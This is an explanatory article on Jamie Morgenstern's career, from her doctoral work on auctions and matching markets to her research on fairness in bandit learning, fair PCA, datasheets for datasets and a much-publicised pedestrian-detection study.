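# The career of the computer scientist Jamie Morgenstern

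## Who is Jamie Morgenstern, and what did she study for her PhD?

Jamie Morgenstern is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, algorithmic fairness and algorithmic game theory. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when automated decisions treat people or groups unequally, and how to measure and limit this. Algorithmic game theory is the study of algorithms whose inputs come from people or firms with their own interests. Morgenstern received her PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania until 2017. After an autumn at Microsoft Research in New York, she became an assistant professor at Georgia Tech in January 2018, and she joined the University of Washington in 2019.

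As a PhD student, Morgenstern mostly studied markets, asking how to run an auction, divide a good or match students to schools when the people involved may misstate what they want. She began her research on fairness in machine learning after her doctorate.

### From Chicago to Carnegie Mellon

Morgenstern studied at the University of Chicago from 2006 to 2010, earning a BS in computer science and a BA in mathematics. She was already interested in game theory's uses in economics, and a computer science course in her second year gave her a way to work on them, according to *Jamie Morgenstern Wants to Bring Fairness to Machine Learning*, a 2018 Georgia Tech interview. She liked theorems that led to efficient solutions for problems with "some relation to the real world". The interview contrasts economists, who tend to assume a perfect description of the world and rational people in it, with computer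 scientists, who often plan for the worst case and expect to have only historical data. Morgenstern thought both approaches were useful but imperfect. She may have tidied up her early motives in hindsight, but the contrast fits her doctoral work well.

Her first papers were about computer security, not economics. In 2010 she and Dan Licata published a paper on security-typed programming, in which a programmer writes security rules into a program's types so that the compiler can reject code that breaks them. A year later, with Deepak Garg and Frank Pfenning, she described a file system that requires proof of permission before it opens a file, with certificates that an owner can revoke or limit to a single use.

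Morgenstern's research changed direction in 2012. Her adviser at Carnegie Mellon was Avrim Blum, who worked on the theory of algorithms and machine learning, and one of their first papers together was about reconstructing evolutionary trees. That same year, she and four co-authors published a result on cake division, the standard name for splitting a good whose parts different people value differently. The Simons Foundation's profile *Jamie Morgenstern, B.S.*, written while she was a student, highlights this result. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and equitable if everyone puts the same value on their own share. Morgenstern and her co-authors proved that some envy-free allocation always produces at least as much total value as the best equitable one.

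For example, suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ann likes only chocolate, Bob likes both halves equally, and each values the whole cake at 1. The best equitable split gives Ann two thirds of the chocolate and Bob everything else. Each values their own share at 2/3, for a total of 4/3. If Ann instead gets all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla, she values her share at 1 and he values his at 1/2. Bob doesn't envy Ann, because he values her half at 1/2 too, and the total rises to 3/2.

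In 2013 she published *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* with Simina Brânzei, Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia. The paper examines how much worse an election's result can be when voters cast their ballots strategically. By then most of her work was in or near mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of an auction, election or market so that self-interested behavior leads to a desired outcome.

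Three awards supported Morgenstern as a student. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship (2010–2013), the Microsoft Graduate Women's Scholarship (2010–2011) and the Simons Award for Graduate Students in Theoretical Computer Science (2014–2016). Her home page lists the same three, but it begins the scholarship's name with "Microsoft Research" and gives dates only for the Simons award. Those dates match the ones in her CV and extend past the end of her PhD.

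She also spent three summers in industry. In 2010 she was a software development intern at Google in Pittsburgh. In 2012 she worked at Bell Labs with Lisa Zhang and Gordon Wilfong, and the next year the three published a paper with William Sean Kennedy on finding communities in networks. Her 2013 internship was the closest to her thesis subject. She spent it with Nikhil Devanur at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where she gave a talk that August called "Simple Auctions with Simple Strategies". A paper of the same name followed in 2015.

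### The thesis

Morgenstern defended her thesis, *Market Algorithms: Incentives, Learning, and Privacy*, in May 2015. Her papers from that year illustrate each of the three topics in the subtitle.

The work on incentives includes the auctions paper with Devanur and a paper on peer review.

Learning here means learning theory, the mathematics of how much data an algorithm needs to generalize and how well it is guaranteed to do so. With Blum and Yishay Mansour, Morgenstern studied how to infer what bidders want from auction outcomes alone.

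Privacy here means differential privacy, a guarantee that an algorithm's output barely changes when one person's data changes. In one project with Blum, she studied whether players who act one after another, as investors do, could avoid disastrous outcomes if they saw a privacy-preserving summary of earlier moves.

Two visits shaped the rest of her PhD work. Aaron Roth hosted her at the University of Pennsylvania in October 2013, and Tim Roughgarden hosted her at Stanford in the fall of 2014. She wrote the school-matching paper described below with Roth and two others, and the paper on auctions with Roughgarden.

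### Learning an auction from past bids

Suppose a seller has one item and wants as much money for it as possible. The economist Roger Myerson had worked out the best auction for a seller who knows the probability distribution of each bidder's valuation, which is the most that the bidder would pay. In the standard case, the seller converts each valuation v into a "virtual value",

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

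where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's valuation is at most v, and f is the matching density. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all of them are negative. For a bidder whose valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the formula gives 2v − 10, so the seller should refuse anything under 5.

Real sellers do not know F, and even if they did, the best auction could be too complicated to use. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015) instead assumed that the seller has a record of valuations from comparable past sales. The seller fixes a class of possible auctions, computes what each would have earned on the recorded valuations, and picks the one with the highest average revenue.

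The method is simple when there is one buyer and one price. Suppose five past buyers valued the item at $2, $4, $5, $6 and $10. Only those five prices are worth testing, because raising any other price to the next observed valuation loses no sales.

| Price | Past buyers who would pay | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 of 5 | $2.00 |
| $4 | 4 of 5 | $3.20 |
| $5 | 3 of 5 | $3.00 |
| $6 | 2 of 5 | $2.40 |
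| $10 | 1 of 5 | $2.00 |

The seller charges $4. If the top valuation were $20 instead of $10, a price of $20 would sell one time in five and earn $4.00 on average, so the seller would raise the price fivefold because of one buyer. This is overfitting, and more data would fix it. The amount needed depends on how wide a range of rules the seller can choose from.

With two bidders, Ann and Bob, and no limit on complexity, the seller could write a rule with a separate clause for every past sale, such as "if Bob bids exactly $6.13, offer the item to Ann at $9.47". That rule would have collected Ann's full valuation every time, but it is useless for the next sale, when Bob bids $6.14. A single price can't be tailored to each past sale in this way, but it may earn far less than Myerson's auction when there are several different bidders.

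The paper's answer is a class of auctions between these extremes. In a t-level auction each bidder has t thresholds, and a bidder's level is the highest threshold that the bid reaches. The item goes to the bidder at the highest level, and a fixed order settles ties. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which leaves no reason to bid anything but one's true valuation. Morgenstern and Roughgarden give an example with four levels and three bidders, where ties go to a before b and to b before c:

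| Bidder | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| b | 1.5 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| c | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6 | 7 |

If a bids 8.5, b bids 7 and c bids 5, then a is at level 3 and the others are at level 1. Bidder a wins and pays 4, since a bid of 4 would have tied at level 1 and a wins ties. If a bids 5, b bids 7 and c bids 6.5, then only c reaches level 2, so c wins and pays 6, even though b bid more. Myerson's rule can also let a lower bidder win, because it ranks bidders by virtual value. The thresholds are a coarse, stepped approximation of the virtual values, and more levels make it finer.

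The paper uses the pseudo-dimension, a standard measure from learning theory, to determine how much data such a class needs. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of past sales that can be given revenue targets so that, for every subset of those sales, some auction in the class meets the targets on exactly that subset. A class with a high pseudo-dimension can fit almost any pattern in a small record of sales, including patterns that are due to chance.

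For a single price the number is 2, which can be proved by counting. As the price rises from zero, each past sale switches from "target missed" to "target met" when the price reaches its target, and back again when the price passes the buyer's valuation. So m sales allow at most 2m switches, and at most 2m different patterns, because the first and last patterns are the same (every target missed). Fitting every subset requires 2^m patterns. Two sales require four patterns, and four are available, but three sales require eight and allow at most six.

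The proof for t-level auctions uses the same kind of counting, with larger numbers. With n bidders there are nt thresholds, and the auctions fall into at most (nm + nt)^(2nt) groups according to how the thresholds and the past valuations interleave. All auctions in a group pick the same winner in every past sale and charge that winner the same threshold. Only the threshold's value can vary, which adds at most m^(nt) patterns per group. The total must reach 2^m, so m can be at most of order nt·log(nt), and the pseudo-dimension therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of thresholds.

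The other half of the argument shows that a few levels are enough. If the bidders' valuations are independent and lie between 1 and H, some t-level auction with about 1/ε + log H/ε levels earns at least 1 − ε of the best possible revenue. Together, the two halves give the main bound. With a record of order H²n/ε³ past sales, ignoring logarithmic factors, the seller can come within a fraction ε of the revenue of Myerson's auction with high probability. Doubling the number of bidders doubles the number of sales needed, and cutting the permitted loss from 10% to 5% multiplies it by eight.

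Richard Cole and Roughgarden had already shown that the amount of data needed must grow at least in proportion to the number of bidders, whatever class of auctions is used. The factor H² reflects the problem with the $20 buyer, and the paper removes it for distributions whose tails are no heavier than an exponential's. The paper also extends the approach from one item to any setting in which each bidder either wins or loses and has a single value for winning.

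The guarantee assumes that bidders are independent, which is a strong assumption when they react to the same news about an item's value. It also covers the amount of data needed but not the computing time, and Morgenstern and Roughgarden say that their learning algorithm is not computationally efficient. The 2015 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning venue, chose the paper for a spotlight presentation, given to 3.6% of submissions. Morgenstern and Roughgarden published a sequel, *Learning Simple Auctions*, in 2016.

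### Privacy as a reason to tell the truth

The school-matching paper uses differential privacy for something other than secrecy. Students rank schools, schools rank students, and a matching is stable if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. A well-known algorithm finds the stable matching that every school prefers, but a student can sometimes do better by lying about her preferences.

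In *Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)* (2014), Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues first recast the algorithm in terms of admission thresholds. Each school publishes a threshold and lowers it step by step until its seats are full, and each student goes to her favorite school among those whose threshold her score clears. Once the thresholds are fixed, a student cannot gain by misstating her favorite, so a lie can help her only by moving the thresholds.

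Differential privacy closes off that route. Formally, it requires that changing one student's data changes the probability of any given set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. If the thresholds meet this condition, no lie can raise a student's expected satisfaction by more than ε + δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. To meet it, each school keeps a deliberately noisy count of its students. This result holds for every student and any preferences, whereas earlier results protected most participants and assumed that preferences on one side of the market were random. It does not guarantee that schools will be honest.

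Because the counts are noisy, each school must leave some seats empty to avoid admitting too many students, and the proof works only if schools are large enough to absorb the loss. The required size grows with the square root of the number of schools, but the constants are enormous. With 100 schools, 10,000 students, scores up to 1,000, ε at 0.1, δ at one in a million and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof has each school hold back more than 700 million seats. The theorem describes what happens as markets grow without limit, and no city could use it as it stands to run admissions.

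## How did her research turn to fairness at the University of Pennsylvania?

Morgenstern began working on fairness about a year after defending her thesis, while she was Warren Fellow of Computer Science and Economics at the University of Pennsylvania. She held the fellowship from 2015 to 2017. Her hosts were the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, and Rakesh Vohra, who works in both engineering and economics.

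The fellowship came from the Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences, an interdisciplinary center that Penn opened in 2013. Kearns was its founding director and Vohra its co-director, according to Penn Almanac's *Launching the Warren Center for Network & Data Sciences at Penn*. In Penn Current's *New Penn center sets sights on solving problems of the digital age* (2013), Kearns promised the center would study the "thorny social implications" of networks and data as well as the data themselves.

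Roth had hosted her for a visit in 2013, and by 2015 they had published the school-matching paper and another on exchanging goods under a privacy guarantee. At Penn she at first worked on similar subjects. Besides her auction work with Roughgarden, she wrote a 2016 paper with Roth, Vohra and two others on whether prices alone can coordinate a market.

### A lender who is still learning

Her first paper on fairness in machine learning, *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), appeared in May 2016. She and her coauthors studied the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. In the paper's main example, one person from each of several groups applies for a loan each day, and the lender can fund only one of them. The lender later finds out whether that person repaid, but never whether the others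 would have.

A lender who stops lending to a group too early will therefore never discover the mistake. In slides for the paper, Morgenstern, Joseph and colleagues (2016) call this a data feedback loop and describe it as a source of bias in machine learning.

Standard bandit algorithms avoid this trap by experimenting. One such algorithm, UCB, computes a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains the option's true average, and picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. An option with little data has a wide interval, so UCB often picks it. The algorithm learns efficiently this way, but a creditworthy applicant can lose a loan to a less creditworthy one just because the lender knows less about the second applicant's group.

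The paper's fairness rule lets the algorithm give one applicant a higher chance of a loan than another only if the first applicant's expected reward really is higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must obey this rule in every round and for every pair of applicants. The rule applies to individuals, so a group that repays less often on average may end up with fewer loans. But a member of that group who is as creditworthy as the day's other applicants must have at least as good a chance as they do.

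The rule is difficult to follow because it applies from the first day, when the lender doesn't yet know how much each applicant is likely to repay. A lender who already knew everyone's expected repayment could obey it at no cost by always funding the best applicant. A companion paper, *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), explains why the rule makes no exceptions. If a small share of rounds could be unfair, an algorithm might always prefer less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists, as long as the two rarely applied on the same day.

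### Linked intervals

The paper's algorithm, FairBandits, changes how UCB uses its intervals. If two intervals overlap, the data do not yet show which option is better, so both must have the same chance of being chosen. FairBandits links every pair of overlapping intervals, finds the option whose interval reaches highest, and chooses at random among that option and all others connected to it by a chain of links. It permanently drops the rest.

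Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three groups, A, B and C, and treats everyone in a group the same. The true repayment rates are 78%, 67% and 50%, and for simplicity the lender's estimates are exactly right, though it can't know this.

| Loans so far to each group still in play | A | B | C | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.68–0.88 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.40–0.60 | one third each |
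| about 1,650 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.42–0.58 | A and B one half each |
| about 4,550 | 0.73–0.83 | 0.62–0.72 | dropped | A only |

In the first row, the intervals for A and C do not overlap, so the lender can be confident that A is better than C. It must still treat them alike, because B overlaps with both. If it dropped C and kept B, it would be favoring B over C, even though B's true rate could be 0.58 and C's 0.59. So B must have the same chance as C, and A the same chance as B. By the second row, C's interval no longer overlaps B's, so the lender can drop C. By the third row, it can drop B.

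The loan counts come from the paper's formula for the width of the intervals, with δ set at 5%. Regret is the gap between what a learner earns and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. While all three groups have equal chances of a loan, the average repayment rate is 65%, so the lender gets an average of 0.13 fewer repayments per loan than it would by lending to A. With A and B left, the shortfall is 0.055 per loan. By the time only A remains, the lender has made nearly 11,000 loans and received roughly 1,000 fewer repayments than if it had always lent to A.

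### What the rule costs

With k options and T rounds, the regret of FairBandits is at most of order √(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. After t rounds in which every option is equally likely to be chosen, each has about t/k observations, so its interval is about √(k/t) wide. In the worst case, all k intervals overlap in a single chain, and the bottom option can be k widths worse than the top one. The loss in that round is then about k·√(k/t), and adding this up over T rounds gives √(k³T).

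Without the rule, the best achievable regret is of order √(kT), so fairness multiplies it by about k. An ordinary algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to k before its average loss per round starts to shrink, while a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. Doubling the number of groups therefore doubles the rounds needed by the ordinary algorithm and multiplies those needed by the fair one by eight.

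Joseph and colleagues also proved that no fair algorithm can avoid the k³ rounds. Their proof uses options whose averages are spaced 1/(3k) apart, except that neighboring options are sometimes exactly equal. Telling a gap of that size from a tie takes on the order of k² observations of an option. Until then the algorithm has to spread its choices evenly over all k options, which brings the total to k³ rounds.

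Lenders usually see an application, not just a group label, and the time a fair learner needs then depends on how the application relates to repayment. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as income and years of employment, the learning time grows only polynomially with d. If people repay exactly when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no past defaults, a fair learner may need a number of rounds exponential in d. Joseph and colleagues explained the difference through an older model of learning, called "Knows What It Knows", in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but any prediction it makes must be accurate. They showed that fair learning is fast for exactly those problems in which such a learner rarely needs to answer "I don't know".

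The companion paper improved the bound for weighted sums, showing that fairness multiplies the best possible regret by at most about k√d. In its experiments, the fair algorithms caught up with ordinary ones after an initial period of exploration.

### Long-term effects and subsidies

Morgenstern and her hosts presented two further papers at conferences in 2017. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) considers decisions that change the options available later, such as a firm's hiring, which affects who applies to it in future. The paper measures an action's quality by its long-term value, because a rule about immediate rewards would prevent a firm from accepting a short-term loss for a later gain.

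Under this version of the rule, the number of rounds needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states the world can be in. The proof uses a row of positions. At each one, one move leads a step forward and the other leads back to the start, and the learner can find out whether going forward is better only at the last position. Until it gets there, it has no evidence that one move is better, so it must toss a fair coin every time. With 20 positions, it needs 19 lucky tosses in a row, which takes about a million moves on average, while a learner without the rule could keep going forward and get there in 19.

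Jabbari and colleagues then relaxed the rule to forbid only favoring a substantially worse action. Their algorithm for the relaxed rule, Fair-E³, needs a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. They proved that this exponential dependence is unavoidable. With two actions and γ at 0.99, the bound contains a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so it is of no practical use for a learner that looks far ahead.

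Vohra and the economist Mallesh Pai joined as coauthors on the other 2017 paper, *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues), which is closer to Morgenstern's doctoral work on incentives. It examines what a platform such as Airbnb can do when its users make the decisions. Each host picks the guest who looks best on past averages and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of others. The platform can't choose guests for the hosts, but it can pay hosts to choose differently.

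If the platform sees everything the hosts see, it can make every choice fair by paying about √(k³T) in total subsidies for k groups and T bookings. This total grows more slowly than the number of bookings, so the average subsidy per booking shrinks toward zero. If an outside regulator sees only which groups the hosts chose, and there are three or more groups, the cost of perfect fairness grows in proportion to the number of bookings. The regulator can reduce the cost to about √(k³T) by tolerating about k² unfair choices, but only in the simple setting where hosts judge each option by its past average. When guests have individual features, the regulator must accept either unfairness or payments in a constant share of all bookings.

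### Measured quality and true quality

All three papers define a person's quality as the reward that the decision maker can expect from choosing that person. A serious objection is that the reward may itself be a biased measurement. Suppose an employer's algorithm learns from supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors rate women lower than men for the same work. With enough data, the algorithm will always prefer men to equally good women, yet it will satisfy the definition of fairness because the men's expected ratings are higher.

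The model allows for bias in the information about applicants by giving each group its own formula linking features to quality. An algorithm can learn, for example, that an SAT score means less in a wealthy group whose members hire tutors. But it learns this from later outcomes, such as grades, and cannot detect bias in those. The companion paper quotes the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which rejected employment tests unless they are "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance". The mathematics in both papers depends on the assumption that the reward meets that standard.

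Morgenstern, Kannan and their co-authors acknowledged this limit, writing that their definition does not address inequities "outside the model". If one group has lower expected rewards because of historical injustice, and no other features are available, the definition allows decision makers to favor the other group. They describe the definition as aligned with "(apparent) meritocracy".

Jabbari and colleagues call the rule necessary but not sufficient for fairness. They point out that it even permits an algorithm to choose group A whenever A's candidate is better and to toss a coin whenever B's is, because the rule never requires anyone to favor the better candidate. In their view, this weak requirement strengthens the negative results but weakens the positive ones. This is a good defense of the lower bounds, since they also apply to any stricter rule that includes this one. It is a weaker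 defense of the algorithms, because their guarantee of fairness is only as good as the outcomes they learn from.

Some later researchers instead assumed that groups have equal rewards in general, then tried to learn each group's bias and correct for it, according to *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024). That would help the women in the ratings example, but the ratings can't confirm the assumption.

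### From one paper to a main subject

Morgenstern's publication list shows how quickly her research turned to fairness in machine learning. None of her eight conference papers from 2015 was on the subject, but one of her five in 2016 was, as were both of those in 2017.

Her CV also lists a 2016 collaborative grant for this research from Penn's Fels Policy Research Initiative, shared with Roth, Vohra, Pai and Sampath Kannan. The five organized a workshop at Penn on January 19 and 20, 2017, which the initiative and the Warren Center sponsored. The Warren Center's *Fairness for Digital Infrastructure Workshop* (2017) lists a discussant for each speaker, often from another field. Cynthia Dwork, whose earlier work on treating similar individuals similarly had influenced the bandit paper, spoke first, with the law professor Cary Coglianese as discussant. Morgenstern spoke next, and Solon Barocas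 of Microsoft Research responded.

Between September 2016 and February 2017, Morgenstern gave a talk called "Towards a Theory of Fairness in Machine Learning" at ten universities, according to her CV, including Georgia Tech and the University of Washington, which both later employed her. The abstract in Georgia Tech's *SCS Faculty Recruitment Series* (2016) lists fairness, privacy and strategic manipulation as problems that arise when algorithms set the prices people pay and choose the advertisements they see. Most of the talk was about the bandit results, and it ended with a brief account of her auction research. She was still working on auctions, and in June 2017 she taught a tutorial on how much data is needed to design them.

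The earliest fairness talk on Morgenstern's CV is one she gave on the bandit paper at Microsoft Research in New York in June 2016. She was a visiting researcher there in the fall of 2017.

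## What did she do at Georgia Tech, and why did it reach the press?

Morgenstern took her first faculty post, in Georgia Tech's School of Computer Science, because of the university's reputation in theoretical computer science, according to a 2018 Georgia Tech interview. She said she had "always cared about social justice" and wanted machine learning to make the world more equitable instead of entrenching historical injustices.

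In the interview, Morgenstern also argues for examining every stage of machine learning, from gathering data to deploying the finished model. Her work at Georgia Tech followed that approach. She helped design a standard way to document datasets, developed a fairer method for compressing data, and tested how well finished models detect pedestrians. The pedestrian study made headlines around the world in March 2019 because journalists took it to mean that self-driving cars would be more likely to hit Black people, though its evidence was much too weak to show that.

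### Datasheets for datasets

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, so developers could easily train a model on data that didn't suit its purpose. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for every dataset. They pointed to commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about as many as 33% of darker-skinned women.

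Morgenstern wrote "Datasheets for Datasets" with Timnit Gebru, Briana Vecchione, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III and Kate Crawford. Much of the research dates from when Gebru, Morgenstern and Vecchione were at Microsoft. The team posted a first draft on March 23, 2018, and *Communications of the ACM* published the journal version in 2021.

The questions follow the life of a dataset:

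| Stage | Examples of what a datasheet asks |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, for whom, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger, and is the sample representative? |
| Collection | Did the people in it consent, and can they withdraw their consent? |
| Preprocessing | Did the creators keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
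| Distribution | What license or other restrictions apply? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about corrections? |

The team tested the questions with product groups at two large US technology companies. These groups tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when those questions had their own section, so the team spread them across the other stages. After advice from outside lawyers, the team also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the work of answering would make dataset creators reconsider their plans.

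A datasheet is only the creator's own account, and Gebru and colleagues say it does not prove what a dataset contains. Creators can't foresee every misuse, and they often lack the demographic information that would reveal a bias. Writing a datasheet also takes time and may expose a company to legal risk.

By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets within product teams. More recent work treats them as an established standard. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding only a few questions about security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to a registry. These papers show that the idea is influential among people who write about documentation, but not how many datasets have datasheets.

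### The price of fair PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is one of the most common ways to compress data. It replaces many measurements per person with a few new ones, chosen to minimize the total squared error in reconstructing the originals. Compressing to one dimension means finding the line closest to the data and moving every point to the nearest spot on it.

Because PCA minimizes total error, it can represent one group accurately while distorting another. Suppose a dataset has two measurements per person and two groups of equal size. Everyone in group A is at (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and everyone in group B is at (0, 3) or (0, −3). PCA projects the data onto the horizontal axis because group A is more spread out. This reproduces A perfectly but moves everyone in B to (0, 0), three units from their original positions. Projecting onto the line through (0, 0) and (4, 3) would instead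 move every point 2.4 units, giving both groups the same error.

| Line | Average squared error, A | Average squared error, B |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (horizontal) | 0 | 9 |
| Fair PCA (through (4, 3)) | 5.76 | 5.76 |

Fairness has a cost here. Group A loses more than group B gains, and the average over everyone rises from 4.5 to 5.76.

In *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018), Samadi, Tantipongpipat, Morgenstern and two colleagues, all at Georgia Tech, used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress photographs of faces, each with 1,764 pixel values. PCA reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's. When the photographs were reduced to 20 dimensions, the gap was as much as 10% of the total error. It remained when they sampled equal numbers of men and women, so collecting more balanced data would not have fixed it.

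Their alternative, fair PCA, compares each group's error with the lowest error possible if the compression were designed for that group alone. They call the difference the group's loss, and fair PCA minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses. In the example, loss and error are the same because each group fits perfectly on its own line. But when one group is harder to compress whatever the method, a rule based only on error might make the other group worse off without helping anyone. Samadi and colleagues proved that the best solution always gives both groups the same average loss. On the face data, fair PCA reduced women's loss and increased men's, bringing both to about halfway between their previous levels.

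The "one extra dimension" in the title comes from the method used to compute the answer efficiently. Standard PCA has a simple formula, but fair PCA doesn't seem to. Samadi and colleagues therefore solved an easier problem in which a direction can be partly included, as long as the shares add up to the permitted number of dimensions, d. They proved that at most two directions need fractional shares, which add up to 1, and that all others are fully included or excluded, so the result has at most d + 1 dimensions.

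In the example, one solution to the easier problem gives the horizontal direction a share of 0.64 and the vertical direction 0.36. The algorithm turns a share λ into a scaling factor of 1 − √(1 − λ), so it shrinks horizontal coordinates to 40% of their length and vertical ones to 20%. The point (4, 0) moves to (1.6, 0) and (0, 3) moves to (0, 0.6). Both points move 2.4 units, as they do with the best fair line. The extra dimension therefore need not reduce the error, but allowing it guarantees that a reasonably fast algorithm will do at least as well as the best fair solution in d dimensions. An extra dimension defeats the purpose when there are only two measurements, but going from 20 dimensions to 21 hardly matters for a face with 1,764 measurements.

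A year later, *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) showed that two groups need no extra dimension. The easier problem can have many equally good solutions, and the paper proved that some of them always fit in d dimensions and that an efficient algorithm can find one. In the example, the algorithm would return a single line, such as the one through (4, 3).

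They also reduced the number of extra dimensions needed for larger numbers of groups. With k groups, the original method could need k − 1, while the new one needs at most √(2k + ¼) − 3/2, rounded down. For ten groups, that is three instead of nine. They also proved that the exact problem is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, even for one dimension, so a fast algorithm for every case is very unlikely.

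In tests in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025), a version of fair PCA based on semidefinite programming, the kind of optimization that Samadi and colleagues used, was slow on larger datasets. A newer method took under three seconds on every dataset.

### The pedestrian study

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) asked in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* whether models that locate people in street scenes work equally well across skin tones. The University of Washington's Allen School, where Morgenstern went next, credits her with the term "predictive inequity" for a model's uneven performance across demographic groups.

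The researchers used BDD100K, a public collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its labels include a box around each person but not skin tone, so the researchers added labels based on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. They grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker.

People labeling skin tone often gave different answers when they saw the same small image twice, so the team kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. Three online workers judged each person in the training images, and a label counted if two of them agreed. They labeled 2,724 people as lighter-skinned and 789 as darker-skinned. Wilson and colleagues themselves labeled the validation images, which they used for the main test. Those images contained 387 lighter-skinned people and only 100 darker-skinned people.

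They tested eight publicly available versions of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, all trained on MS COCO, a general photo collection. They scored each one by average precision, a measure out of 100 that rises when a model finds more of the people in the images and falls when it raises false alarms. A detection counts only if the area shared by the model's box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, reaches a set threshold. A box of the right size can be off to one side by up to a third of its width at the 50% threshold, but by only a seventh at the 75% threshold.

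| Required overlap | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Average over thresholds from 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

The models were therefore almost equally good at roughly locating people in the two groups. The difference was mainly in how tightly they drew the boxes. A loose box could still matter when a car needs someone's exact position, but it is very different from missing the person altogether.

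Wilson and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the gap. Partly hidden people are harder to detect, but when the team removed them from the data, the average gap was still 4.8 points. Time of day did not explain the gap either. For a model trained on the driving images, the gap in daylight was 2.6 points, close to the 2.8 points for all images. At night the model detected darker-skinned people better than lighter-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

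They also tried giving darker-skinned people more weight in training, because the training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people. Tripling the weight improved both groups' scores and narrowed the average gap from 2.8 points to 1.9.

The small sample is the study's most serious weakness. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They argued that the gap was probably not due to chance, because it appeared in many models and training settings. But all the models in the main test were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people. If those people happened to be hard to draw accurate boxes around, every model would show a gap.

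A result in the appendix adds to the doubt. The eight models had not been trained on the driving dataset's training images, so the team could also test them on that much larger set. The gap disappeared there, with average scores of 56.2 for lighter-skinned people and 57.6 for darker-skinned people. It reappeared only when the team removed partly hidden people, at one point on average and 3.5 points at the 75% threshold. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap's unexpected disappearance led them to look at occlusion, and choosing a check after seeing the data makes a chance finding more likely.

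### Headlines and criticism

The study appeared about a year after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and its subject was easy to understand. Morgenstern explained why the work appealed to her in Georgia Tech's *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias* (April 2019). She said that lenders can blame biased results on historical patterns, but carmakers have no such excuse, because "no one deserves to be hit by a car."

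Vox's *Study finds a potential risk with self-driving cars* opened by telling readers with dark skin that they might be more likely than their white friends to be hit by a self-driving car. Axios' *How human bias seeps into autonomous vehicles' AI* (2019) repeated the claim the next day without the "might". Georgia Tech's article reported that the models were nearly 5% less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. That misreads the result, because the five points were an average over overlap thresholds, not the share of pedestrians missed. The article also said that the team had corrected the inequity by reweighting, but reweighting had only reduced it.

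Vox warned readers to take the study "with a grain of salt" because it had not been peer reviewed and had not tested any system in use on the road, The Washington Times (2019) reported. The headline spread more widely than these warnings, and in June 2020 Streetsblog USA was still presenting the finding as new and as a fact about driverless cars.

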